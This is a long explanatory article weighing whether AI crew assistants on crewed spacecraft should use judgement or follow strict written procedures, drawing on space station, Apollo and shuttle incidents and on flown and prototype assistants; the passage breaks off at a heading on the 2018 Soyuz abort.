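# AI crew assistants for spacecraft: judgement under time pressure or strict procedure

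## How crews, ground controllers and automatic systems share decisions on a spacecraft

An AI crew assistant is software aboard a crewed spacecraft that monitors the vehicle's systems, diagnoses faults, advises the astronauts and, in some designs, carries out actions itself. Space agencies have tried simple versions in orbit since 2018. Interest has grown with plans for long stays on the Moon and flights to Mars, where astronauts will not be able to rely on Mission Control as they do now. When Earth and Mars are farthest apart, astronauts would wait about 45 minutes for a reply to a question, and some faults can cause damage before the reply arrives.

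Designers have to decide how freely an AI crew assistant may choose a response to a fault, and which responses it may carry out alone. Judgement means choosing a response by weighing the situation, and it can lead to responses that no document prescribes. A procedure is a written, checked sequence of steps for a known task or fault. Human spaceflight already combines the two, for example on the International Space Station.

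### An anomaly on the space station

An anomaly is any departure of a spacecraft system from its expected behaviour, such as a pump that runs cold or a pressure that drifts. Ground controllers, rather than the crew, usually notice it. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues point out in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that station astronauts typically cannot see most of the telemetry (sensor readings from the vehicle) that controllers watch, because nobody expects them to monitor it.

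If the problem is serious, an alarm sounds. Hornyak explains in *Emergency, Caution, and Warning System* that the alarm system notifies people in orbit and on the ground of a hazard that needs crew action. Alarms on the station come in three grades (emergency, warning and caution), each with its own tone, though crews have complained that the tones are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the usual sequence, according to NASA material on alert design, a message appears on a display, an astronaut presses a button to silence the tone, and a link on the display leads to the relevant malfunction procedure.

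By then, software may already have acted. Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is conventional software that compares readings with preset limits, identifies which component has failed, and sends the command that engineers chose in advance for that fault, such as a switch to a backup unit. The command is often a form of safing, which puts a system into a pre-planned safe state until people know the cause of the fault. FDIR does not weigh options; it is fast and predictable for the faults its designers anticipated, but no help with others.

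Crews and ground controllers work from flight rules and procedures. A flight rule is a decision the mission team makes before flight about what to do if a certain condition occurs, such as how many working thrusters a capsule needs before it may approach the station. A procedure gives the steps to follow. In its account of the Apollo mission rules, NASA recommended writing down as many responses to abnormal situations as practical, partly because the work forced the whole planning team to coordinate. Arguing over the rules also taught controllers and astronauts how to find the best response to a situation nobody had planned for.

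The ground team is large. In the slide set *From Space to Street*, Vera (2025), a senior NASA scientist, counts about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, in 22 console disciplines, with roughly 660 years of combined console experience. The Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers who know the hardware work on anomalies, adds more than 30 people. Buckland and colleagues count more than 80 people at consoles across the two groups. Controllers run some procedures entirely from the ground. When an astronaut has to do the work, they follow along live, often read the steps aloud, and sometimes halt the procedure while they consult fault trees and debate what to do next. They occasionally have to improvise a troubleshooting procedure, and according to Defense Media Network, the team always discusses the risk before starting.

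A cooling failure in 2013 involved each of these layers in turn. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues reconstruct the event in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*. The pump that circulates fluid through Cooling Loop A shut down automatically after a low-temperature warning. The station's other loop could not carry the full load, so critical systems were at risk of overheating. A controller in Houston immediately began the restart procedure while colleagues worked out which equipment to power down and which to move to contingency cooling. The astronauts carried on with their normal day. After half an hour, the loop was running again but was still colder than it should have been, even with the flow control valve set to bypass cooling completely. Controllers began testing the valve by hand, and engineers searched historical and manufacturing data that existed only on the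 ground. The investigation ran around the clock for 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

The automatic response handled the first moments of that failure, and the written procedure covered the next half hour. After that, people with the right records had to work out what to do.

Sometimes controllers have little time to decide. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* describes how five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. Astronaut Butch Wilmore took manual control after the first failure. After the third, calling off the docking was no longer an option, and after the fourth he could not fully control the vehicle. Controllers diagnosed the failures as they happened and restored all but one thruster through a series of test firings, and the capsule then docked automatically. According to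 Wu, the controllers were working close to the limits of the flight rules or outside them.

### What distance changes

All of this depends on a quick radio link. NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) gives a one-way delay of up to 22 minutes at Mars and blackouts of up to three weeks around superior conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars. A damaged ship also could not get home quickly. A Mars mission would last about three years, and Vera notes that a crew only three or four weeks out would need about a year to return. Nobody can send spare parts during the transit.

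Communication delays become a problem at distances much shorter than that to Mars. Parisi and colleagues expect round-trip delays of 5 to 14 seconds on the coming lunar missions, against about 3 seconds on Apollo, because the network that relays the signals adds delay. They reviewed real Apollo and space station incidents and asked at what delay ground control could no longer have done its part. At about 3 seconds, the crew has to do the piloting. Somewhere between 5 and 10 seconds, controllers can no longer oversee an astronaut's work effectively. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some time-critical decisions alone, and at around ten minutes the ground can no longer manage the state of the vehicle, so all the immediate work has to be done on board. Parisi and colleagues call the thresholds beyond 3 seconds notional, since no mission has yet flown with such delays.

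How much a communication delay matters depends on the fault's time to effect, which is how long the fault can go unanswered before it does serious or irreversible harm. During the Apollo 13 emergency, controllers believed that one fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data, and the normal data transfer alone took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they went and talked three astronauts through it at once, with constant questions and confirmations in both directions. At a Mars mission's greatest distance from Earth, the crew would wait 44 minutes for the answer to their first question. When the time to effect is shorter than the round trip, somebody or something on board has to make the decision.

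Vera counts 35 significant incidents on the Apollo missions, about three per mission. The station has had about 29 Class 2 alarms a year, which require the crew or the ground to act immediately to prevent injury, death or damage to the station, but only 1.7 incidents a year have needed urgent diagnosis. This suggests that most alarms have a recognised cause and a response that is already written. Few cases need fresh diagnosis, but a long mission should expect some. Buckland and colleagues add that the station had three or four such cases a year in its early "burn-in" phase, which is the more relevant rate for a new Mars ship.

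From station records, NASA estimates a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one unforeseen failure during the transit to Mars would quickly threaten the crew or the mission. At the station's average of 1.7 incidents a year, and assuming they occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 72 per cent over a nine-month transit and about 99 per cent over three years. NASA's estimate must therefore be based on a higher rate of failure or a longer exposure.

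NASA also calculated that if the crew dealt successfully with such failures 98 per cent of the time, the likelihood of losing the crew or the mission would still exceed 1 per cent, which the agency classes as very high. The crew would have to succeed 99.985 per cent of the time to bring that likelihood below 0.1 per cent.

These numbers underlie one of NASA's formal risk ratings. NASA calls the combination of crew, vehicle, ground experts, data and displays a human-systems integration architecture. Its Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to astronauts, ranked by likelihood and consequence, including the risk that this architecture will be inadequate. For Buckland and colleagues, that risk is essentially that the crew will be unable to keep the vehicle functioning. The board rates it red, or high, for lunar-surface and Mars missions.

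Serious trouble is already fairly likely near Earth. Buckland and colleagues put the general rate of malfunctions and errors above 10 per cent even for missions of under 30 days, and on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo flights the astronauts relied heavily on real-time expertise from the ground to get through a significant anomaly. Near Earth, that expertise usually limits the damage to lost mission objectives. On a lunar mission of more than 30 days, or any mission to Mars, the same malfunction can kill the crew, because help comes late, spares are few and evacuation is slow or impossible. Most of this analysis comes from one group of researchers around NASA's Ames Research Center and extrapolates from flights near Earth. The incident counts are reliable enough, but it is much less certain how a small crew would cope alone.

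Parisi and colleagues imagined the first two hours of the 2013 cooling failure with a 20-minute one-way communication delay. Four astronauts would face around 30 alarms. One would carry out the restart procedure while another checked the steps, and the other two would decide what to shut down. When the cooling loop kept getting colder, the crew would have to test the valve themselves, since controllers would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose present state they could not see. Someone would also have to keep Earth informed throughout. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the work would overwhelm a crew of that size, and that no single set procedure would resolve the failure.

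### The assistants so far

No AI assistant that has flown comes close to taking on that load. Those tried so far mostly answer questions, find documents and operate minor equipment.

The best known is CIMON, a floating sphere that Airbus and IBM built for the German Space Agency at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. It reached the space station in 2018. DLR's *CIMON* lists cameras for recognising faces, microphones for locating a speaker, and 12 internal fans for following an astronaut around. *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, 2025) describes the first version as capable of basic conversation and help with experiments, but dependent on a connection to Earth. *Astronauts in space will soon resurrect an AI robot friend called CIMON* reported that a second version went into storage on the station in February 2020 to await a software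 upgrade and a new mission. Its latest known trial was in July 2025. IBM's *German, Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* (2025) reports that the Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi gave CIMON voice commands to steer a Japanese camera drone, Int-Ball2, in another module, and used the drone's pictures to find hidden objects such as a Rubik's Cube.

China's Tiangong station received a newer kind of assistant, Wukong AI, by cargo ship on 15 July 2025 (China Daily, 2025). It is a large language model (an AI model trained on text that can answer questions and reason in words) with a knowledge base of aerospace standards, and it combines a model in orbit with another on the ground. The day before a spacewalk, two astronauts asked it for the work schedule and received links and guidance, which one of them called "highly comprehensive". The China Astronaut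 Research and Training Center, which developed the system, says it can also provide information to help handle faults. The center made this claim after one month of use, and the spacewalk preparation is the only task in the report.

NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which has not yet flown in space, began as a joint proof of concept with Google. It is meant to help a designated crew medical officer diagnose and treat symptoms when no doctor is within reach. Kelly (2025) writes in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* that the team scored it with the kind of structured examination used in medical schools and that early results "showed promise", though he gives no figures and works for Google. The project has since moved off the cloud. Red Hat, the software company that supports the present version, says the assistant now runs offline on a ground twin of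 a computer aboard the station and can handle images as well as text. NASA was still testing it at the end of June 2026, according to Tarre (2026) in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*. Red Hat says the next step is a demonstration to the agency's leadership.

The French space agency CNES has gone furthest towards an assistant that carries out tasks, with AI4U, now called AMAIA. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple classifier that matches common requests to a fixed list of commands and responds in about 0.2 seconds. Requests it cannot match go to a language model, which reasons in steps, picks software tools, reads the results and continues until it has an answer, usually within 5 to 12 seconds. Through those tools, AMAIA can search manuals, read sensors, switch lights and pumps in a simulated habitat, and drive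 a prototype rover. Six people used its text chat for a month during a simulated mission at the Mars Desert Research Station and liked it. As of mid-2025, however, CNES had measured the system's speed but had not formally evaluated how often it was right.

Amazon's Alexa also flew on the Artemis I mission as a technology demonstration, and crews in simulated missions have worked with Daphne-AT, an experimental assistant for diagnosing spacecraft faults. People in spaceflight remain wary of AI assistants. Bensch and colleagues interviewed 3 astronauts and 12 other spaceflight experts, several of whom had worked with CIMON. One engineer wanted a system that works "ten times out of ten". An instructor would keep an AI assistant in a support role, away from spacewalks, until its responses were really reliable. Some of that scepticism comes from older and weaker systems, so it is better evidence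 of the standard users will demand than of what current models can do.

### Choosing a response and carrying it out

Designers of these systems make two separate choices that debates often confuse. One is how freely the assistant chooses a response, from picking an item on a fixed list to composing a new plan. The other is whether the assistant offers its choice to the crew as advice or carries it out. Authority is the right to carry out an action, as distinct from the technical ability to do it. For example, software connected to a valve may be able to close it without having the authority to do so.

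In existing systems, freedom of choice and authority to act don't always go together. FDIR has no freedom of choice but a good deal of authority, and it stopped the station's cooling pump without anyone's permission. NASA's medical assistant can reason about whatever symptoms an astronaut reports, but it can only recommend a treatment. In AMAIA, the fixed classifier and the language model can both switch off the same water pump, so the language model has more freedom to interpret a request and no less power to act on it. That may be harmless in a simulated habitat, but on a real ship someone should decide deliberately whether to allow it.

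Following a rule can mean acting immediately. NASA has published an account of a night when an alarm in Mission Control signalled an ammonia leak into the station. The controller responsible told the flight director straight away that the crew should already be starting the emergency response "while I confirm". The response came before the diagnosis because people had settled that order beforehand. Controllers can also use their judgement to wait, as when they halt a procedure to argue over a fault tree or hold back a command because they cannot see what state the vehicle is in.

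Supporters of broad judgement would let the assistant choose responses that no procedure prescribes, and carry them out when time is short, because the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody foresaw. Supporters of strict procedure would limit it to responses that people wrote and checked before flight, because a wrong improvisation could make a survivable fault fatal. Those in between would let the assistant investigate and advise freely, but keep the crew in control of almost every action that changes the vehicle.

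## The case for letting the assistant use judgement

Supporters of broad judgement argue that written procedures mostly assume only one thing has gone wrong. Experts in Mission Control make up for this today, and supporters want an assistant that could do the same for a crew on the way to Mars.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from NASA researchers who do not fully share it. They want software that helps astronauts think, but doubt it could replace them.

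### Where written procedures run out

Wu, Parisi and colleagues confirm in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* that most anomalies have a prepared response, but Vera describes these responses as "one failure deep". A procedure for restarting a dead pump, for example, assumes that the power supply, the sensors and the backup pump all work. If two things fail together, the procedure for one may depend on equipment that the procedure for the other switches off.

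Planners cannot write a procedure for every combination of failures. A ship with 100 components, each of which can fail in only one way, has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Real components fail in several ways, and the right response also depends on how the crew has set up the ship that day. Most pairs need no special treatment because the two faults don't interact, but engineers have to work out in advance which pairs do, and they can miss some.

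Even for a single fault, the prepared response may be wrong if the cause is not the one its writers expected. The station's 2013 cooling failure came close to this, and throughout it the station was one further failure away from losing all its cooling. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, who replay the event for a Mars crew in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, point out that equipment would overheat with the pump off, but that running the pump with the control valve jammed could let very cold fluid freeze a heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak. A crew that completed the restart procedure and saw the pump running might well conclude that the loop was safe.

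Good planning can also make people overconfident. Holbrook, Nemeth and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 station staff and watched four spacewalks for *Best Practices for Organizational Resilience in the International Space Station (ISS) Program*, a study they completed in 2017. They found the planning for known faults so thorough that some staff presumed it covered every risk. In their view, more procedures can reduce some kinds of error but do not give an organisation the flexibility to handle surprises.

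### What the experts on the ground do

Station flight controllers train for an average of two years before they qualify. McTigue, Panontin and colleagues estimate in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit* that the average controller on duty has 12 years of relevant experience, more than seven of them at the console for one system. Controllers also listen to more than a dozen voice channels at once to catch problems in other systems that might affect their own.

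Astronauts could not train long enough to match this. Wu gives the present ratio as ten months of training for each month of a mission, so a three-year voyage would require 30 years of training. Flight operations experts think two years is the most anyone should consider. Wernher von Braun, who drew up early plans for a Mars expedition, wanted a crew of at least 70 so that it would have its own experts and technicians. NASA's researchers now assume a crew of four. Earth could still send advice, but if controllers took 15 minutes to work on a problem and signals took 20 minutes each way, the advice would be based on data almost an hour old when it reached the crew.

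In *Content and Representation of Information Needed to Support Time-Constrained Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider it neither feasible nor useful to give the crew all the data that controllers use, since four busy people could not take it in. The researchers interviewed expert problem solvers in spaceflight and similar fields, and followed flight controllers through training simulations and real events, to find out what experts do with the information they have.

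Controllers learn a routine called "failure, impact, workaround". They identify what has failed, trace what else it affects, and find a way around the problem before the damage spreads. Vera lists four things they consider as they decide: time to effect, the next worst outcome, a common cause and confirming cues. Ed Van Cise, a NASA flight director, lists preparing for the next worst failure among the things teams do in training.

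McTigue and colleagues describe a training simulation in which inexperienced controllers missed the next worst failure. The station's internal cooling loops carry water past the equipment, and its external loops carry ammonia to the radiators. The loops meet at heat exchangers, where a breach could let toxic ammonia into the cabin.

When the simulation began, one of two audio controllers had already failed, the pump on an external cooling loop had shut down, and the laboratory's two internal loops were running as one. Then a data unit that carried sensor readings from the laboratory failed, and the team could no longer see how the low-temperature part of the cooling system was performing. The trainee responsible for that system did not understand why this mattered, and the team put off rebooting the unit. The instructors responded by simulating an ammonia leak. The trainees could not see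 any data on the leak or work out which loop it was in, so they had to vent both. On a real station this would have caused irreversible damage, and the crew would probably still have died.

An experienced controller could have used Vera's four considerations after the data unit failed and before the leak began:

- **Time to effect.** A dead data unit harms nobody by itself, and the cooling kept running, so the trainees had some reason to leave it for later. But the unit's failure would hide a leak, and a leak would harm the crew too quickly for anyone to reboot the unit first. The team had to finish the reboot before any leak started, and nobody could know when that might be.
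- **Next worst failure.** With the loops joined and the readings gone, the worst thing that could happen next was an ammonia leak. McTigue and colleagues conclude that the team should have put the reboot ahead of less critical work and separated the loops again in preparation. A procedure written for the data unit alone would have no obvious reason to mention the cooling loops.
- **Common cause.** The pump, the audio controller and the data unit might have failed independently, or they might have shared a faulty power supply. If they shared one, a reboot would be only a temporary repair, and other equipment on the same supply could fail next. The instructors had chosen the faults, but a controller on a real shift would have to check.
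- **Confirming cues.** The absence of a leak warning means little when the unit that would transmit the readings is dead. A controller would look for evidence by another route, such as a falling quantity of ammonia in the external loop or a rising cabin pressure. The opposite mistake is possible too. In January 2015, the station's crew took shelter in the Russian segment after an apparent ammonia leak, which turned out to be an error in a data unit of the same type.

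These questions apply to almost any fault, but the answers depend on how the ship is set up at the time, so supporters of judgement would rather teach an assistant to ask the questions than give it a longer list of answers. An assistant with a good model of how the ship's systems connect could work through the questions after every fault, including minor ones that a tired astronaut would ignore.

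Other expertise is harder to turn into questions. Wu and colleagues describe the 1969 launch of Apollo 12, when lightning struck the rocket twice in its first minute. Alarms indicated a complete failure of the electrical system and then of the main navigation system, and the telemetry on the ground turned into what looked like random numbers. Within minutes, one controller recognised the pattern because he had happened to see the same numbers in an earlier test of the equipment that prepares sensor signals for transmission. Mission Control told the crew to switch that equipment to its second power source, and normal readings returned.

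Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, call such cases "unknown knowns", because the information needed to solve the problem exists but the person facing it fails to make the connection. An assistant might do better than a person here because it could store the records of every ground test and compare them all with the current readings, whereas Apollo 12 depended on the right controller being on shift.

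### People who overruled a rule or a machine

Spaceflight also offers cases in which a rule or an automatic response was about to make matters worse and somebody stopped it in time.

On 12 December 1965, Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford were in their Gemini 6A capsule when the rocket's engines lit and then shut down in less than two seconds. The cabin clock had started, which was supposed to mean that the rocket had left the pad. The mission rules required the crew to eject immediately in that case, because a rocket that had risen even slightly would fall back and explode. Schirra did not pull the ejection ring. A plug at the base of the rocket had dropped out early and started the clock, but the rocket had not left the pad, and the two men flew in it three days later.

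The rule used the clock as a sign of lift-off. Schirra had better evidence. He knew what lift-off felt like from riding a rocket into orbit in 1962, and this time he felt no movement. He also knew that ejecting could injure or kill both astronauts. If he had been wrong, he would have had almost no time to correct it.

The shuttle flight STS-51-F, on 29 July 1985, depended on a controller's judgement about sensors. On each main engine, two sensors measured the temperature in a fuel pump's turbine, and the shuttle's automatic controls would shut the engine down if the readings went over a limit. Nearly six minutes after launch, both sensors on the centre engine had failed, and the controls shut that engine down although it was healthy. About two and a half minutes later, a sensor on the right engine began to fail too. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, quickly recommended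 that the crew inhibit the limits. They did so with a cockpit switch, which prevented any more shutdowns based on those readings, and the shuttle reached a lower orbit than planned.

Howard knew that the same kind of sensor had just failed on another engine, so a shared fault in the sensors was more likely than two overheating engines. She also knew that losing a second engine at that point could destroy the shuttle and kill its seven astronauts. The automatic system took neither fact into account. It compared a temperature with a limit meant to keep an overheating engine from breaking apart.

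The 2024 Starliner docking, when Wilmore and the controllers had to deal with five failed thrusters, took longer and is less clear-cut. The NASA press release that Wu quotes gives an orderly account in which test firings restored four thrusters, Starliner then had the fault tolerance it needed to approach, and the teams went ahead with the docking after a last check 10 metres from the station.

The astronauts remembered it as more frightening. Suni Williams, Wilmore's crewmate, called it "a very precarious situation". Wilmore told the news site Ars Technica that the capsule had already passed the point at which the flight rules required it to leave. But backing away would also have needed thrusters, and he doubted that the capsule could get home without them. The rule was based on leaving being the safe choice, and the people involved knew that this time it might not be. Wilmore later praised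 the controllers who know their systems so well that "they come up with a plan on the fly".

Still, the controllers let the capsule come closer only after they had used their improvised plan to restore the margin the rules required. Starliner is therefore good evidence for using judgement about how to get back within the rules, but weaker evidence for ignoring them.

### Training a machine to use judgement

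The case for judgement applies to AI crew assistants because modern language models can do more than follow instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prefers to train them for judgement. It explains why in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 to describe the values and character it wants Claude to have.

Anthropic argues that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and that following them rigidly leads to poor outcomes when they no longer serve their purpose. Good judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations. Anthropic also argues that training an AI on a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. If developers trained Claude to always recommend professional help when a user raised an emotional topic, even when this did not serve the user, Claude might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than helping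 the person. Similarly, a spacecraft's assistant trained to follow procedure strictly might learn to complete checklists whether or not they help the crew.

Anthropic also acknowledges that rules have advantages. They make behaviour more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate into bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense when errors are serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when there is reason to doubt a model's judgement, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Anthropic gives Claude a few absolute prohibitions and asks it to prefer cautious steps, such as raising a concern, to drastic action on its own.

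Errors on a crewed spacecraft usually have serious consequences, and there is good reason to doubt an assistant that nobody has tried in a real emergency. So Anthropic's general preference for judgement does not settle whether a crew assistant should use it, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. Anthropic is also explaining its own design choice, not reporting an experiment that compared judgement with strict procedure.

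Supporters of judgement reasonably answer that rules help only when one fits the situation. When two faults interact in a way nobody planned for, following the nearest procedure may be a serious error, and doing nothing may be no more cautious. A crew with a freezing cooling loop cannot leave the pump on or off indefinitely, so someone has to choose.

Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case specific to spacecraft in *AI Space Cortex*. They designed a control system for a robotic lander on an icy moon such as Europa. A traditional spacecraft responds to a serious fault by entering a safe mode and waiting for instructions from Earth. On Europa, each wait would use up part of a short mission, because the lander would have a finite battery, radiation would steadily damage its electronics, and it might be able to contact Earth for only about 40 hours in each 85-hour orbit.

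Touma and colleagues accept that scripted operations can work in places that engineers understand well, such as the Moon and Mars, but consider them insufficient where the terrain and materials are largely unknown. There, they want "pre-trained behaviors rather than hard-coded, predetermined logic". In their system, one language model reasons about telemetry and another, which can interpret images, helps choose where to dig for samples. They tested the system on a lander with a robotic arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and introduced faults that it had to detect and recover from. Recovery could mean trying again or recalibrating a damaged arm.

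The design is more conservative than that slogan suggests. Touma and colleagues kept a state machine (a program that moves between a set of conditions according to fixed rules) to direct the robot's tasks. A separate system detects faults and traces their source using a model of how the hardware should behave, and the state machine then selects the recovery action. The language models have the most freedom in scientific choices, where a mistake may waste a sample. The lander also carries no crew, so even an error that ended the mission would not kill anyone. The work supports the idea that learned behaviour can operate alongside fixed logic on a spacecraft, but it gives little reason to let a language model control life support.

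### How far the human cases carry over

The main objection to these examples is that Schirra, Howard and the Apollo 12 controller were highly trained, and that we know their stories because they ended well, which hides how often improvisation fails. Safety researchers sometimes select for success on purpose. A project sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, studied accidents in which a flight crew's intervention had prevented the worst outcome. Studying such cases is a good way to learn what skilled people contribute, but it cannot show how often their judgement is right.

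*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005), a NASA study, discusses 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations that flight crews had sent to a US safety database. Twenty-two were "textbook" situations that closely matched what crews practise in simulators and had a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of those well, but only 6 of the other 85.

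These figures support both sides. About four in five of the reported situations did not match training and checklists, which supports the claim that procedures leave large gaps. But when crews had to rely mainly on their own judgement, they handled only 7 per cent of cases well, against 86 per cent of textbook cases. Pilots choose whether to file these reports, so the proportions may not hold for emergencies in general, and the non-textbook cases were probably harder to begin with. Even so, the gap is too large for a few famous successes to outweigh.

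Mission Control's experts can misjudge problems too. NASA's station programme requested the study by Holbrook and colleagues after a 2013 spacewalk in which water leaked into an astronaut's helmet and impaired his sight and breathing. A week earlier, the team had blamed water in the same helmet on a leaking drink bag. Investigators partly attributed the missed warning to "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it yet.

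Supporters can fairly reply that an assistant's judgement on the way to Mars should be compared with that of four tired people without expert help, rather than with Mission Control at its best. The crew's situation would be closer to that of the pilots in the 85 difficult cases. To be useful to them, an assistant would not need to match Jenny Howard, but it would need to be right more often than they would be alone and make only mistakes they could catch.

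Whether an assistant could manage that depends partly on how much the people's training mattered. At a 2018 NASA meeting on support for independent crews, discussions suggested that existing intelligent tools could solve only problems similar to past ones, while people supplied creative thinking and specialist knowledge. Wu and Vera went further in their report on the meeting and called humans far better at adaptive problem-solving than any current or foreseeable technology. Parisi and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that machines would not replace human innovation. These judgements predate current language models, so they are weak evidence about what an assistant could do now, and only tests on unfamiliar failures can settle the question.

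Part of the objection holds however capable the models become. Schirra could feel that the rocket was not moving. An assistant would need a motion sensor, a connection to it, and some reason to trust the sensor over the clock. Engineers would have to provide the sensor and the connection before launch, so even an assistant that reasons well would depend partly on their foresight, as a procedure does.

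The cases also support less freedom than they first appear to. Schirra declined to take an irreversible step, and Howard asked the crew to block an automatic one. Neither invented a new way to operate the vehicle, and Howard could not flip the switch herself. Engineers had fitted it because they expected someone might need to overrule the automatic shutdown. An assistant with the same role would watch for automatic responses that rest on bad data and warn the crew, or perhaps delay the response for a few seconds. It would need much less authority than an assistant allowed to reconfigure the cooling system on its own.

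Defenders of written rules can add that each of these episodes suggests a better rule. After Gemini 6A, for example, engineers could require a sign of movement as well as a running clock before a crew ejects. Supporters of judgement accept this, but point out that the better rule comes after the emergency. The station has had people aboard for more than 25 years, which gave the ground team time to collect such lessons, and the team could improvise while it learned. The first crew to leave for Mars will have a new ship and will have to get through some failures before anyone has written rules for them.

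## The case for holding the assistant to written rules

Defenders of strict procedure accept that the first Mars crew will face failures nobody has written rules for. They would prepare by writing and rehearsing more rules before launch, rather than let software generate new responses in flight.

Supporters of written rules argue that a flight rule is already a product of judgement. Engineers, controllers and astronauts debate it months ahead, when they have time to consult whoever knows the system best and change their minds. An assistant that follows the rule gives the crew the benefit of that work within seconds.

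### Judgement exercised in advance

NASA's mission rules began modestly. Gene Kranz, who later directed the first Moon landing from Mission Control, had been at the agency for about two weeks when his boss, Chris Kraft, sent him to Cape Canaveral. Kranz (1998) recalls being told to write a countdown and some mission rules for an early test launch. By 1969 the rules filled a book, NASA's *Mission Rules* (1969), which is dated two months before Apollo 11 lifted off. It covers each phase of the flight and then each of the spacecraft's systems.

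NASA also tested the rules on the people who would use them. In *Oral History 2 Transcript*, Kranz (1999) says that a simulation supervisor sat in on planning meetings and noted where people could not agree or had settled a question only because it was late in the day. The supervisor then built training cases to see whether the team would stand by its own rules. Harold Miller, who ran NASA's early work on simulation design, writes in *The Early Days of Simulation and Operations* (2013) that his group rarely asked how probable a failure was. Controllers once dismissed a simulated loss of the whole control centre as unrealistic. Then a bulldozer cut the power cables and shut the centre down for hours, and the team quickly wrote backup procedures.

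The Apollo team took the communication delay, which supporters of judgement often cite, as a reason to decide in advance. During a lunar landing, controllers saw data that was about three seconds old, and reacting and speaking took more time. Below a certain height, which depended on the speed of descent, the lander would hit the surface before its engine could stop the fall. In training, Kranz's team repeatedly waited too long and crashed, or aborted when they didn't have to. He concluded that they had to set boundaries beforehand and, in his words, "make up your mind before you're actually into the problem".

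### The Apollo 11 program alarms

The best evidence for preparation comes from that same training. On 5 July 1969, 11 days before launch, simulation supervisor Dick Koos put Kranz's team through another simulated landing. Smithsonian magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes how he triggered a 1201 computer alarm. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, did not know what it meant and called an abort.

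Bales explained his reasoning in Smithsonian magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*, which Bucking Bar (2019) quoted at length in *Apollo 11* on an airline pilots' forum: "Something was going on we didn't understand, so I thought we should abort." His guess was sensible but wrong. Koos told the team afterwards that they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters were still working, and considered an abort only if they found something else wrong. They told him he was full of baloney, but Kranz ordered Bales to write rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales phoned late that night to say that Koos had been right, and the team spent four hours the next day practising alarms.

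In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998), Peter Adler, who helped program the lander's computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explains what the codes meant. The computer gave each job a small block of memory to work in, and it had seven standard blocks and five larger ones. If a new job needed a block and none of the right size was free, the computer raised an alarm, 1202 for a standard block or 1201 for a larger one. It then restarted, dropped less important jobs, and resumed essential ones, such as steering the engine, close to where they had stopped. MIT had tested these restarts extensively, so an occasional alarm meant that the computer was overloaded but still flying the lander properly.

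Bales and Jack Garman, an engineer who supported him from a back room, had about 40 alarms to consider, most of them harmless. For about ten that required judgement, they decided that the landing could continue if the alarm did not come too often and nothing else seemed wrong. Garman kept the handwritten list under the Plexiglas on his console. On the web page for his talk, *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, Garman calls the list the official result of the study that followed the aborted simulation.

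On 20 July, 316 seconds into the descent, Buzz Aldrin reported a 1202 alarm, which repeated 40 seconds later. Neither he nor Neil Armstrong had seen it in training, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*. Bales remembers having 10 to 15 seconds to decide. Garman told him over the headset that the alarm was not coming too fast. The guidance data still looked good, and Bales called "Go". In an account published by the technology company Heraeus, he recalls that astronaut Charlie Duke relayed the call to the crew without waiting for Kranz to confirm it. Three more alarms followed, and the crew landed.

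Bales abandoned a landing that could have gone ahead when he had only his own judgement to go on. Fifteen days later he faced the same kind of alarm with a rule to follow, and he made the right call within seconds. Engineers had also prepared the computer. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* reproduces a NASA account in which software reviewers insisted on at least 10 per cent spare memory for unforeseen events. Unneeded data from a radar used up that margin during the landing and set off the alarms.

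Supporters of judgement can rightly reply that the rule never defined "too often", and that somebody still had to decide whether anything else seemed wrong. But the rule reduced an open question about an unfamiliar alarm to two checks that Bales and Garman could make in a few seconds. A more serious weakness is that the rule existed only because the trainers, with Garman's help, had picked the right fault less than two weeks before launch. By Garman's account, the computer was not supposed to be able to run out of time.

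Kranz also kept one rule loose. Some people at NASA wanted it to state exactly how much telemetry the team needed to continue the landing. He and Kraft fought to leave the decision to the flight director, and won. The signal then dropped out just before he had to approve the final descent. He waited about 40 seconds, got a brief burst of data, and had his controllers decide based on the last valid readings. He calls it "a pure judgment call". So even the Apollo rules left room for judgement, but they specified who would exercise it. A strict design for a crew assistant could likewise reserve such decisions for the commander.

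### The Soyuz launch abort of 2018

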